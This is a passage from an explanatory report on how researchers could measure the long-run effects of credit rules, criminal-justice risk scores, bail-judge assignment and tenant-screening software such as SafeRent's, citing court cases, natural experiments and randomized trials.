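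The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued on 27 May. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies whose work includes statistical analysis and software for lenders. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect on 21 July, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Its writers expect the case to reach the Supreme Court, which has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. In August a federal appeals court ruled for the lender in another disparate-impact case. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), the appeals court found that the trial court had not abused its discretion. The Chamber had asked for a broader ruling against all such claims.

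Disparate-impact claims over mortgages can still be brought under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court interpreted in 2015 as allowing them. No similar federal alternative covers car loans, credit cards and most business loans, so lenders in those markets now have less reason to test their models for unequal effects. Those tests are often the only records that pair a model's decisions with applicants' estimated race.

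The CFPB acknowledged that it lacked the data to quantify many of the rule's benefits and costs, according to a lawyer quoted in National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. Nine days after that rule, the bureau cut back a planned source of such data. Its revised rule on small-business lending drops the price of the loan and the reason for refusal from what lenders must report, and excludes merchant cash advances, agricultural loans and small transactions. Lenders must comply from January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB final rule narrows small business lending data collection requirements* (2026).

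Researchers could study the effects of the new credit rule because it took effect nationally on a known date. They could compare mortgage refusals before and after July 2026 in two groups of states, using those whose own laws still allow disparate-impact claims to estimate what would have happened without the rule. There is no public file of applications for credit cards and car loans, where the law changed most.

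## Criminal justice: risk scores and judges assigned by chance

Points-based scores reached American criminal justice more than half a century before the FICO credit score. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men on parole from Illinois prisons. He compared them on 21 characteristics and gave each man one point for every characteristic on which men like him had broken parole less often than average. Of the men with 16 or more points, 1.5 percent had broken parole, compared with 76 percent of those with four or fewer.

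From 1933 Illinois employed prison staff to prepare such predictions for its parole board. The characteristics Burgess used included the nationality of a man's father, his work record and the type of neighbourhood he came from. The method therefore counted a man's neighbourhood against him before the HOLC began grading neighbourhoods.

The federal parole board, later the US Parole Commission, began testing its Salient Factor Score in 1972 and soon used it nationwide. The score and the seriousness of the offence determined a recommended range of months in prison. An early version awarded points for finishing school, for recent work and for a plan to live with a spouse or children. A man whom employers had turned away therefore scored worse and could expect to serve longer, which would make it harder to find his next job. The board later dropped these items. Congress abolished parole for federal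 crimes committed from November 1987 onward.

These systems are old enough for researchers to study their effects over a lifetime. Someone who left a federal prison in 1974 at 25 was 77 in 2026. The board used the score to sort prisoners into four bands, from "very good" to "poor", and a single point at the edge of a band changed the recommended time in prison. Researchers could compare people on either side of an edge, as they do with mortgage applicants near a credit score of 620.

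Nobody seems to have done this. The Commission's own researchers compared the score with the later crimes of people who had left prison, over up to five years. That tested how well the score predicted crime, but not how a longer stay affected the prisoner. Don and Stephen Gottfredson followed more than 6,000 men from California prisons of the early 1960s for over twenty years, but they traced arrests, not earnings or health.

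The University of Chicago holds Burgess's papers, and the Illinois State Archives hold old prison registers. The 1940 and 1950 census returns are public, so a researcher could look in both for a man who left Joliet prison in 1935. For the federal prisoners, the Census Bureau already has the 1979 tax returns that Aaronson and colleagues used to trace the children of the graded streets. The hard part is finding the individual score sheets, which were kept in case files that agencies often destroy some years after closing a case. Without the sheets, there is no record of the score each prisoner received.

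### Strict judges and lenient judges

For more recent defendants, economists can use a natural experiment that doesn't require a risk score. Many courts give a case to whichever judge is on duty. Some judges are much stricter than others, so two similar people arrested a day apart can get different decisions by chance.

Suppose a strict judge jails 50 percent of defendants before trial and a lenient one jails 30 percent, and courts later convict 55 percent of the strict judge's defendants and 52 percent of the lenient judge's. The two groups were alike at the start, so the three-point difference in convictions must come from the 20 in every 100 defendants whom only the strict judge would jail. The effect on those people is:

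effect = (average outcome with strict judge − average outcome with lenient judge) / (share jailed by strict judge − share jailed by lenient judge)

Here it is (55 − 52) / (50 − 30) = 0.15, so detention raised their chance of conviction by 15 percentage points. With many judges, researchers measure each judge's strictness for a given defendant from all of that judge's other cases, because otherwise the defendant's own result would help to predict itself.

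The calculation depends on three conditions. Defendants must be assigned to judges at random. The judge must affect the later outcome only through detention, which isn't the case if the same judge also presides over the trial. And the stricter judge must jail everyone the more lenient one would, and some others. If one judge is stricter on drug cases but more lenient on drunk drivers than the other, the last condition fails and the formula combines gains and losses from different people.

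In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used this design to study more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami (American Economic Association, *Guilty until proven innocent*, 2018). They linked court files to tax records. Detention raised the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mostly because more defendants pleaded guilty. It had no net effect on future crime, because it prevented some offences before trial but increased offending afterwards. Three to four years later, those detained were about 9 percentage points less likely to have a job in the formal economy, and they received less in employment- and tax-related benefits.

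In Dobbie, Goldin and Yang's explanation, someone in jail has a weak position in plea bargaining and may accept a conviction to get home sooner, and the conviction then deters employers. The harm is one of the better-documented slow ones in this literature, although researchers have followed the defendants for only a few years. The court files can still be linked, so economists could repeat the analysis when the defendants reach retirement age.

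The estimate covers only defendants on whom judges disagree. It leaves out those whom every judge would jail, such as a man accused of murder, and those whom no judge would, such as a first-time shoplifter. A risk score is probably most likely to change the treatment of the defendants on whom judges disagree, so the estimate is a useful guide to how much damage a bad score could do.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

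A court that wants to know whether its judges or software make mistakes faces the selective labels problem, because nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released.

Released defendants are also not a representative sample, because judges try to release the safer ones. An algorithm trained only on them can underestimate the risk of those who were jailed. Comparing misconduct rates between racial groups among the released can also mislead, since judges may have applied a different standard to each group.

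*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses the chance assignment of judges to estimate the missing outcomes. For example, four judges might release different shares of similar Black defendants.

| Share released (percent) | Misconduct among the released (percent) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 18 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 80 | 24 |
| 90 | 27 |

Each ten-point increase in a judge's release rate adds riskier people and raises the misconduct rate by three points. Extending the line to a judge who releases everybody gives an estimated misconduct rate of 30 percent for the whole group. Suppose the same method gives 20 percent for white defendants. A researcher can then work out how any one judge treats people from the two groups who would behave the same way.

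| Per 100 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would offend or miss court if released | 20 | 30 |
| Of these, the judge releases | 12 (60%) | 15 (50%) |
| Would do neither | 80 | 70 |
| Of these, the judge releases | 68 (85%) | 56 (80%) |
| Released in total | 80 | 71 |

The judge's raw release rates differ by 9 points, partly because misconduct rates differ. But the judge also releases Black defendants 10 points less often among people who would offend, and 5 points less often among people who would not. If there are equal numbers of each race, a quarter of all defendants would offend, so the average gap between people with the same future behaviour is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5, or about 6 of the 9 points.

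In New York City, Arnold and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates was of this kind. They found evidence both of racial bias and of judges using race as a rough guide to risk. The measure includes disparate impact from any source, so it would also capture disparities caused by a judge who never thinks about race but gives weight to something that differs by race.

The extrapolation is the method's weak point. If the most lenient real judge releases 90 percent of defendants, there are no data for the last ten points, and the trend may not stay linear there. An arrest also doesn't always reflect a crime. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, for instance because of the feedback in predictive policing, Black defendants will have more recorded misconduct for the same behaviour. The method would then overstate how much of the gap is due to differences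 in risk and understate how much is due to discrimination.

The same approach works for software, including software that no court has used. Dobbie, Arnold and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, tested a sophisticated machine-learning algorithm and a simple regression on New York bail cases. Both discriminated against Black defendants, although neither was trained on race or ethnicity. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) later traced this to inputs, such as a criminal record, that differed systematically by race even among people with the same potential for misconduct. When they removed those differences, the algorithms stopped discriminating and became more accurate, because the correction also dealt with the missing outcomes.

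These studies rely on some judges being stricter than others. If one program made every bail decision in a court, defendants with the same record would always get the same decision, and researchers would have no strict and lenient judges to compare. Consistency is usually an argument for using software, but it would take away researchers' best natural experiment in this field.

### Virginia and Kentucky

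Courts have mostly given risk scores to judges as advice. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite an estimate that over 60 percent of the US population lives somewhere that uses risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions. They also explain why apparent successes are hard to interpret. New Jersey's pretrial jail population fell substantially around the time the state adopted a score in 2017, but the same reform also cut back cash bail, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop to the score.

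Virginia's courts began using a risk score at sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a low score led to a recommendation for diversion from jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) first tested whether judges responded to the recommendation by comparing offenders just below the score cutoff with those just above it. Those just below, who got the lenient recommendation, were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges clearly responded, though fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion got it.

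A cutoff study can't show whether the score made sentencing harsher or milder overall, because it compares people who all had scores. To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac used difference-in-differences, comparing defendants who were eligible for the assessment with those who were not, before and after the courts adopted it. For nonviolent offenders, the net effect on incarceration and sentence length was precisely estimated and close to zero, because shorter sentences for low scorers offset longer ones for high scorers. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

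The score counted youth as a strong sign of risk, but Virginia's judges, like judges elsewhere, had long treated it as a reason for leniency. After the score was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants', and their sentences grew by 12 percent. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53 percent. Judges who ignore the score can therefore protect some defendants from harsher punishment.

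Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on the gap between Black and white defendants, but they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. In the courts that seemed to follow the score most closely, the gap widened. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges were more likely to be lenient with a white defendant with a high score than with a Black defendant with the same score.

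Crime's failure to fall is more likely due to the score's modest accuracy than to any harmful effect of prison. Even the prediction model that Stevenson and Doleac built explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. They also tested whether prison makes people more likely to offend, which would cancel out the benefit of jailing the riskiest. Using the cutoff as a source of chance variation, they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Judges seemed to use the score less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

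Kentucky had a similar experience with bail. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without cash bail the default for most low- and moderate-risk defendants. Stevenson's earlier study of more than a million Kentucky cases found a marked change in how judges set bail but only a small rise in releases. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose. The change wore off as judges returned to their old habits. After allowing for different trends in different regions, Stevenson found no change in racial disparities in detention.

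Because of this fading, a study of Kentucky's first year would have overstated the score's long-run influence on judges. But in Virginia, a person who got a longer sentence in 2003 because of a point or two went on living with the consequences after the judge stopped looking at scores. Someone sentenced at 21 that year is now in their forties, and researchers can still use the cutoff to find a comparison group for their earnings and health.

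### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score in a randomized trial before adopting it, which hardly any court had done. The score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and criminal history to rate a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered the cases as they came in, which in effect decided at random which ones included a PSA. The trial ran from mid-2017 until the end of 2019.

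*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that commissioners, the officials who set bail, moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with the second-highest rating for new crime, 45 percent got a "signature bond", meaning release without paying money, when the commissioner had the score, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

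Later outcomes did not change measurably. In cases with a score, 28 percent of defendants had a new arrest or citation for a crime before their case ended, compared with 27 percent in cases without one. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect", which is stronger than the data allow. The interim data contain about 950 cases in each group, so the 95 percent confidence interval around a one-point difference extends about four points either way. Doubling the groups would only reduce this to about three.

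The trial also offers a way round selective labels. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) counts a decision as wrong if a defendant given a signature bond then offends, or if one given cash bail would not have offended on a signature bond. The second kind of error can't be observed. But because the lottery made the two groups alike, the same unknown number in each, say *q* in every 100, would offend if given a signature bond.

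As an invented example, suppose that *q* of every 100 defendants would offend if given a signature bond. Without the score, 75 get a signature bond, of whom 15 offend and 60 do not. The wrong decisions are those 15 plus the defendants who would have behaved well but got cash bail, so the total is 15 + (100 − *q*) − 60 = 55 − *q*. With the score, 14 offend and 61 do not, so the total is 14 + (100 − *q*) − 61 = 53 − *q*. Nobody knows *q*, but it cancels when we subtract one total from the other, so the score prevents two wrong decisions in every 100 cases.

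In the real data the score did not improve on the commissioners' accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that simply following the PSA would have produced more errors than the commissioners made for missed hearings and violent crime, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble. A 2024 large language model deciding on its own also did worse, though it is a poor guide to current models.

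### The score or the judge?

A weak result like this could mean that the score was poor, that the commissioners ignored it, or that bail makes little difference to what people do. A score affects a defendant only if it changes the decision, so its average effect is roughly:

effect of the score = share of decisions it changes × effect of the decision on those people

Suppose a score sends 5 extra defendants in every 100 to jail, and jail lowers their chance of having a job by 9 percentage points, as it did in Philadelphia and Miami. Average employment among everyone scored then falls by 0.45 percentage points (0.05 × 9). A trial would almost certainly miss a drop that small, even though the loss is serious for the five people jailed.

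Griffin and colleagues suspect that both parts of the product were small in Dane County. Defendants with high and low PSA ratings missed court at surprisingly similar rates, so commissioners learned little from the score. The researchers also estimate that the choice of bail affected whether defendants would offend or miss court for only about 5 percent of them, who would do so on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

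A second trial of the same score shows how much the score's effect depends on who receives it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in four Utah counties, where judges set bail from paper files without a hearing. The table gives percentages of all cases in each group, calculated from the counts for both trials.

| | Dane County, no score | Dane County, with score | Utah, no score | Utah, with score |
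|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score recommended release without cash bail | 64 | 65 | 66 | 64 |
| Judge ordered it | 75 | 74 | 18 | 24 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70 | 76 | 42 | 48 |

The PSA recommended release for about two-thirds of defendants in both places, and seeing it raised judges' agreement with the recommendation by about 6 points in both. In Wisconsin this didn't change the total number of releases, but in Utah, where judges were already much harsher, it raised releases by 5 points. The Utah tables imply that about 17 percent of defendants with a score and 16 percent of those without had a new arrest or citation within two years, a difference that could easily be chance.

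Any evaluation of the PSA therefore measures its effect with a particular set of judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) illustrates this by rerunning the Dane County cases with simulated judges who respond to the score in different ways and examining how the measured effect changes. A court that read the Wisconsin results and then told its judges to follow the score would be adopting a policy the trial did not test.

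Imai and colleagues also criticise risk scores in general, because a score predicts who will offend if released, while a judge needs to know whose behaviour bail would change. Some defendants will behave the same way with or without cash bail, whether or not they offend. For others, cash bail prevents a crime, and for a few it may cause one, perhaps because they lose a job. A score that ranks people only by risk doesn't distinguish these groups, so it may lead judges to set bail for people whose behaviour it won't change.

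The Dane County trial randomized cases, so someone arrested more than once could have a score at one hearing and none at the next. The Utah trial randomized people, and each person stayed in the same group for every arrest during the trial. If harm from scores accumulates because each bail decision affects the next, only the Utah design keeps a repeatedly scored group separate from an unscored one.

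That separation began to weaken on 3 January 2020, when Dane County started giving judges the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo, announced the change. Researchers can still follow the original groups for decades, but people from the unscored group who returned to court after that date also had a score. The two groups therefore become more alike as the follow-up gets longer, and researchers become more likely to miss a real harm.

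### Joining court files to census and tax records

Following any of these groups over decades requires records from outside the courts. The Criminal Justice Administrative Records System (CJARS), a project of the University of Michigan and the US Census Bureau, collects files from courts, prisons, and probation and parole agencies across many states. The bureau replaces names and birth dates with the same kind of anonymous code it used for the children of the graded streets. Approved researchers can then match a felony charge in one state to a prison term in another and to earnings, benefits and household members in federal data. How far back the records go varies widely by state, and people who give police a false name or birth date are easily missed in the matching.

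The economists Manasi Deshpande and Michael Mueller-Smith used CJARS to follow the effects of a benefit decision for two decades. In 1996 Congress changed the rules for Supplemental Security Income, which pays cash to poor families with a disabled child. Young people who turned 18 after 22 August 1996 were much more likely to face a review under the stricter adult criteria, and many lost the benefit. Those who turned 18 a few weeks earlier mostly kept it. The 18th birthday works as a cutoff, like the credit score of 620, and nobody could have timed it around the law.

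Losing the benefit raised the number of criminal charges by 20 percent over the following two decades. The increase was concentrated in crimes that bring in money, such as theft, burglary and fraud, and the yearly chance of being in prison rose by 60 percent. The difference in benefits between the two groups shrank over time because some people who had at first kept theirs lost them later, but the difference in charges persisted. Although officials rather than software made these decisions, the study is the closest criminal justice equivalent to the redlining research, since it has a treatment record, a comparison group, outcomes more than twenty years later and a key linking them.

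For research on risk scores, CJARS can supply the outcomes and the key for linking records. Its files record charges, convictions and sentences, but not the risk score a judge had when deciding. A pretrial agency, a sentencing commission or a county clerk may hold that score, if anyone kept it. A researcher would have to get it released and matched before the linked data could show that a defendant from Dane County or Virginia had been scored.

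## Tenancy: screening reports and the missing record of refusals

American landlords do not have to report the rental applications they refuse. A rejected applicant may get an email and then look elsewhere, and no public file records the refusal. Mortgage lenders, by contrast, have to report most of the applications they refuse, and courts keep a file on every defendant, even when the risk score is missing from it.

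### From court file to refusal

Suppose an applicant named Carla wants to rent a flat. The landlord sends her name, date of birth and Social Security number to a screening company. The company searches for her name in eviction cases it has already bought or scraped from the courts. It adds a credit report and sometimes a criminal background check, then sends the result to the landlord. According to *The “Scarlet E”* (Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues, 2025), a study of eviction records in Illinois, some reports offer little more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

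Some tenant screening reports include a score. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), from a lawsuit against SafeRent Solutions, a national screening company, describes one such product. One of several proprietary models turned the applicant's data into a three-digit number. SafeRent compared that number with criteria the landlord had set and reported that the application should be approved, approved with conditions or declined.

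Errors can enter at each step. The company may attach a stranger's case to Carla because the names are similar, the same kind of false match that occurs when researchers link old censuses. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes this risk, along with the use of withdrawn charges, in a case study of CrimSAFE, a criminal-record tool sold by CoreLogic. A 2018 lawsuit accused CoreLogic of breaking the Fair Housing Act with the tool, and CoreLogic maintained that its reports were neutral.

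An accurate report can also mislead. Screening reports typically list eviction filings, whatever the outcome. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, about two-thirds of filings between 2000 and 2016 led to an eviction order, and the sheriff enforced about a quarter. If a landlord refuses everyone with a filing, about a third of those people never had an order against them. Federal rules bar companies from reporting judgments more than seven years old, but Liao and colleagues note that the rules are hard to enforce.

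Afterwards the screening company may have the score, the landlord may have the decision, and Carla may have the email. Neither the screening company nor the landlord learns where she ends up living. An archive of credit files wouldn't help much, because the three big credit bureaus have reported no public records except bankruptcies since 2018. An eviction case can therefore count against Carla without appearing in her credit file.

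There is better evidence on how many landlords use these reports than on how much weight they give them. In a 2017 survey of 689 landlords by TransUnion, which sells screening reports, 90 percent relied on online screening companies. Property managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of the rents that rent-setting software recommends. Refusing a person is a different decision from accepting a price, but the same managers may well defer to screening recommendations too.

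### The SafeRent case

Fortune (2024) reports that in spring 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, got an email saying a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. Louis held a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of the rent, and became the lead plaintiff in a class action against SafeRent.

The plaintiffs argued that SafeRent scored voucher holders on the wrong information. Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al.*, a summary by one of the plaintiffs' law firms, says that housing authorities pay on average more than 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. The score ignored these payments but counted credit history, including debts unrelated to renting. The plaintiffs argued that this produced lower scores for Black and Hispanic applicants, because the median credit score in October 2021 was 612 for Black consumers, 661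 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers.

SafeRent replied that landlords made the final decision, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. In July 2023 the judge let the Fair Housing Act claims go ahead, partly because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that landlords relied solely on the score. At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it occurred. SafeRent then settled while denying wrongdoing, so no court ruled on whether the score was discriminatory.

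The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts approved the settlement on 20 November 2024 (*Final Approval Order*, 2024). SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million. Of this, $1.175 million was for tenants, administrative costs and awards to Louis and a second plaintiff, and up to $1.1 million was for the lawyers.

SafeRent also agreed to change its product for five years. Landlords who use its "affordable" model now get the underlying information without a score or recommendation. Landlords who use its other models get a score only if they certify that the applicant has no voucher. SafeRent may use a new score for voucher holders if an outside body, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance, finds it valid for them. But it can still pass on an ordinary credit score from another company if it names the source, so information about the debts that the plaintiffs objected to can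 still reach the landlord.

### A list of people the software turned down

The lawsuit also produced a treatment record of a kind researchers rarely get. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024) required SafeRent to hand over the names of everyone in Massachusetts for whom its score had led to a recommendation of "decline" or "accept with conditions" since 25 May 2020. The list covered almost four years and was to include Social Security numbers where SafeRent could reasonably supply them. These numbers could serve as a key for matching people to other files.

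The SafeRent record lacks a comparison group because it leaves out the applicants SafeRent approved. It also doesn't show what each landlord decided, who held a voucher, or anyone's race. Tenants who claimed money had to document their voucher or swear that they had one, and for the race-based claim they had to swear that they identified as Black or Hispanic.

SafeRent's full database would be much more useful. Each landlord set a threshold, so researchers could compare people who just missed it with people who just passed it at the same landlord. SafeRent had to know the threshold to make its recommendation, so researchers wouldn't have to guess it, as they do in mortgage lending when they try to identify which lenders enforced a minimum credit score of 620. With Social Security numbers, a statistical agency could look up both groups' earnings and addresses decades later. The list from the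 lawsuit is confidential, and the settlement's administrator can release it only under the agreement's terms, by court order or with both sides' written consent.

The change in SafeRent's product is a second opportunity. Researchers could compare voucher holders with other applicants at the same buildings, before and after SafeRent removed the score from voucher holders' reports. Housing authorities pay the landlords, so the authorities' records should show when and where a voucher holder found a home. The five years end in about 2030, after which SafeRent may score the two groups alike again.

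### When a court hides an eviction case

More than a dozen states and cities have passed laws to seal eviction records. Illinois did so temporarily during the pandemic, and the dates of its law created a natural experiment. Liao and colleagues obtained both sealed and public cases from the Cook County court and looked for them in data that a company supplies to landlords.

| Case filed | Status at the court | Found in the company's data |
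|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 to 16 May 2021 | Sealed afterwards | Nearly always |
| 17 May 2021 to 31 March 2022 | Sealed at filing | 0.4 percent |
| From 1 April 2022 | Public | About 68 percent |

Sealing an eviction case worked only if the court did it immediately, because a screening company that had already copied the case kept it. This supports a recommendation in Upturn's *How to Seal Eviction Records* (2022) that courts seal cases automatically at filing.

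The economists then compared tenants whose cases landlords filed just before and after 1 April 2022. Those with a public record were 5.5 percentage points more likely to move within a year and 3.1 points more likely to be "doubled up", meaning they lived with friends or relatives because of economic hardship. If the whole effect on doubling up came through screening data, it would be about 4.6 points for tenants whose cases appeared there (3.1 / 0.676). The economists detected no effect on the use of homelessness services, and their estimates for credit scores and debts were too imprecise to rule out serious damage.

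Liao and colleagues suggest that tenants with a public record give up looking for their own lease sooner and move in with someone else. That would explain why they moved more at first and why the increase in doubling up was still visible after two years, though less precisely estimated. But people whose cases start in spring also move at different times from those whose cases start in winter. After two years, the difference in moves was no larger than the usual seasonal difference, so part of the first-year difference may also be seasonal. The team used cases from before the pandemic to check for this.

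This study is the closest anyone has come to measuring what a screening record does to a tenant, although the researchers could see only where people lived, not their failed applications. They could also follow the same tenants for much longer, because the earlier cases stay sealed. The difference between tenants with sealed cases and those with public ones should shrink from about 2029, when the seven-year limit starts to apply to judgments in the public cases.

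Most sealing laws will be harder to study. Some require tenants to petition a judge, which takes knowledge and resources (Network for Public Health Law, *Limiting Public Access to Eviction Records*, 2025). Massachusetts has let tenants petition since May 2025 if their case was dismissed, decided in their favour or settled by paying what they owed (Renzi, *Massachusetts Eviction Sealing Law Strengthens Housing Access for Renters*, 2025). Tenants who petition are probably better organised than those who don't, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate the benefit of sealing. Sealing also hides the treated cases from researchers. The Illinois team could get them only because the law temporarily allowed scholars to request them.

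### Limits on criminal-record checks

Some cities restrict landlords' use of criminal records. Similar "ban the box" laws, which limit employers' questions about criminal history, suggest a problem for researchers, because employers who can't see records may become warier of Black and Hispanic men in general. Liao and colleagues cite work on this statistical discrimination by Agan and Starr and by Doleac and Hansen.

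Hiding criminal records from landlords could hurt applicants who have none, as Chile's deletion of default records reduced borrowing among some people who had never defaulted. A researcher who used applicants without records as the comparison group would then overstate the benefit to people with a record. Comparing cities with and without such a law avoids this error if the cities had similar trends before the law.

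Another date for a before-and-after comparison is 25 November 2025, when the US housing secretary wrote to public housing authorities and owners and substantially changed the protocol for criminal screening, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Private buildings outside federal housing programmes could serve as a comparison group, though their tenants are usually better off.

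### Rebuilding the dates when landlords bought software

No public register shows when a landlord began using a particular program. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) faced the same problem with software that recommends rents in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, and reconstructed the dates from sources not created for research.

To find out when property managers adopted pricing software, researchers started with surveys of participants at a housing industry conference from 2008 to 2011. The surveys listed companies using the software and survived in archived copies of a website. The researchers then went through press releases in which the two main vendors announced new customers, and filled gaps with web searches and property managers' social media pages. They matched the adoption dates to annual rents and occupancy for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019,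 about a quarter of the buildings and all twenty of the largest management companies used the software.

The reconstruction has a known error because the rent data list only each building's manager in 2019. If a company that used the software took over a building in 2015, the building is counted as using the software from the date the company adopted it, which may be years too early. Like false matches in linked records, this generally biases the estimate towards zero.

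During the 2008–2010 recession, buildings with rent-setting software cut rents and filled more flats than similar buildings without it. In the recovery they charged more and had more vacancies. A statistical model of renters' choices fitted the data better if users of the same software set prices to maximise their joint profit than if each maximised its own. Calder-Wang and Kim did not see the algorithm and do not claim to have detected an agreement between landlords, but they estimate that pricing for joint profit added an average of $25 a month to the rent of 4.2 million flats. At that rate, a tenant who stayed ten years would pay an extra $3,000.

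The same approach could work for tenant screening, because vendors have the same reasons to advertise their customers. Most landlords already used some form of online screening by 2017, so the useful dates would be earlier, or when a large property manager switched vendors or began using a score. Press releases rarely mention small landlords, and they don't include score thresholds.

Outcomes are harder to measure, because rent and occupancy data cover the building and refused applicants never live there. Researchers could use address histories to see whether different people moved in after a building adopted a screening score. To find out what happened to refused applicants, they would have to start with everyone renting nearby before the change and follow them wherever they moved, as Aaronson and colleagues did with children from the graded streets. Most of those renters would never have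 applied to the building, so the average effect across the group would be small.

### What an eviction does to a tenant

The best long-run evidence in this field concerns eviction itself. *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) linked housing court cases in New York City and Cook County to records of earnings, homeless shelters, hospital visits and credit. Tenants were already in trouble before they reached court, and the average evicted tenant's earnings fell by $337 a quarter in the year before the case. The study therefore relied on the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges, the method used in studies of bail.

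An eviction order raised the chance of staying in an emergency shelter during the following year by 3.4 percentage points, to more than four times the rate among tenants who were not evicted. It lowered quarterly earnings by $323 (8 percent) in the first year and $613 (14 percent) in the second. Hospital visits rose by 29 percent in the first year. Black and female tenants accounted for most of the effects on housing and work.

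Eviction reduced earnings mostly in the first two years, but its damage to credit grew. Collinson and colleagues combined several credit measures into an index of financial health. On this index, evicted tenants were about 0.1 standard deviations worse off in the first two years, 0.21 after three to four years and 0.26 after five to six. Credit history goes into screening scores such as SafeRent's, so an eviction could lead to refusals, and then to worse housing and more debt. The growing credit damage is consistent with such a loop, but they didn't test for one.

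These figures can't serve as an estimate of the effect of a refused application. The study compares tenants who received an eviction order with tenants who went to court and did not. Both groups had a filing that a screening company could report, so the comparison leaves out much of the harm from the filing. An evicted tenant also loses a home by a certain date, while a refused applicant may still have one. And someone refused over an old credit-card debt may never have been to housing court.

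Court files also miss many forced moves. *Estimating eviction prevalence across the United States* points out that the files leave out informal evictions, in which a landlord pushes a tenant out without going to court, and don't show whether a tenant left after a filing.

### Housing rules in 2026

The SafeRent plaintiffs relied on disparate impact, which the Fair Housing Act still allows, although the CFPB has dropped it from its credit rules. Since 2013 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has had a rule on how to prove such claims in housing. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) recounts that the first Trump administration rewrote the rule in 2020, a federal court soon struck down the new version, and the Biden administration restored the old one in 2023.

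On 14 January, HUD (2026) proposed deleting its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule and leaving the matter to the courts. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) notes that the department did not call disparate impact claims invalid. Tenants could still sue, but judges would have no federal regulation setting out who has to prove what.

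In August HUD proposed a second cut, to its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, so only HUD can challenge unintended effects under these rules. The Justice Department removed the equivalent provisions from its own regulations in December 2025. Comments on HUD's proposal were due in October 2026, and HUD does not appear to have finalised either change.

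In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in housing (National Fair Housing Alliance [NFHA], 2026). The case against SafeRent also relied on Massachusetts law, so a similar suit could rest partly on state law. If federal claims become harder to win, researchers will probably see fewer lists like the one SafeRent had to produce, and most will come from states with strong laws of their own.

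## How large and how old an effect must be before it shows

A researcher with SafeRent's full database and a lawful way to link it to tax records could still miss a real harm, because the harm may be too small to detect among the people in the data or too recent to have grown.

A study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that it would probably find. By convention, "probably" means 80 percent of the time, with a test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no effect. Such a test reports an effect when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that size, about half of all studies would miss it by bad luck. It has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80 percent of studies to catch it:

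minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

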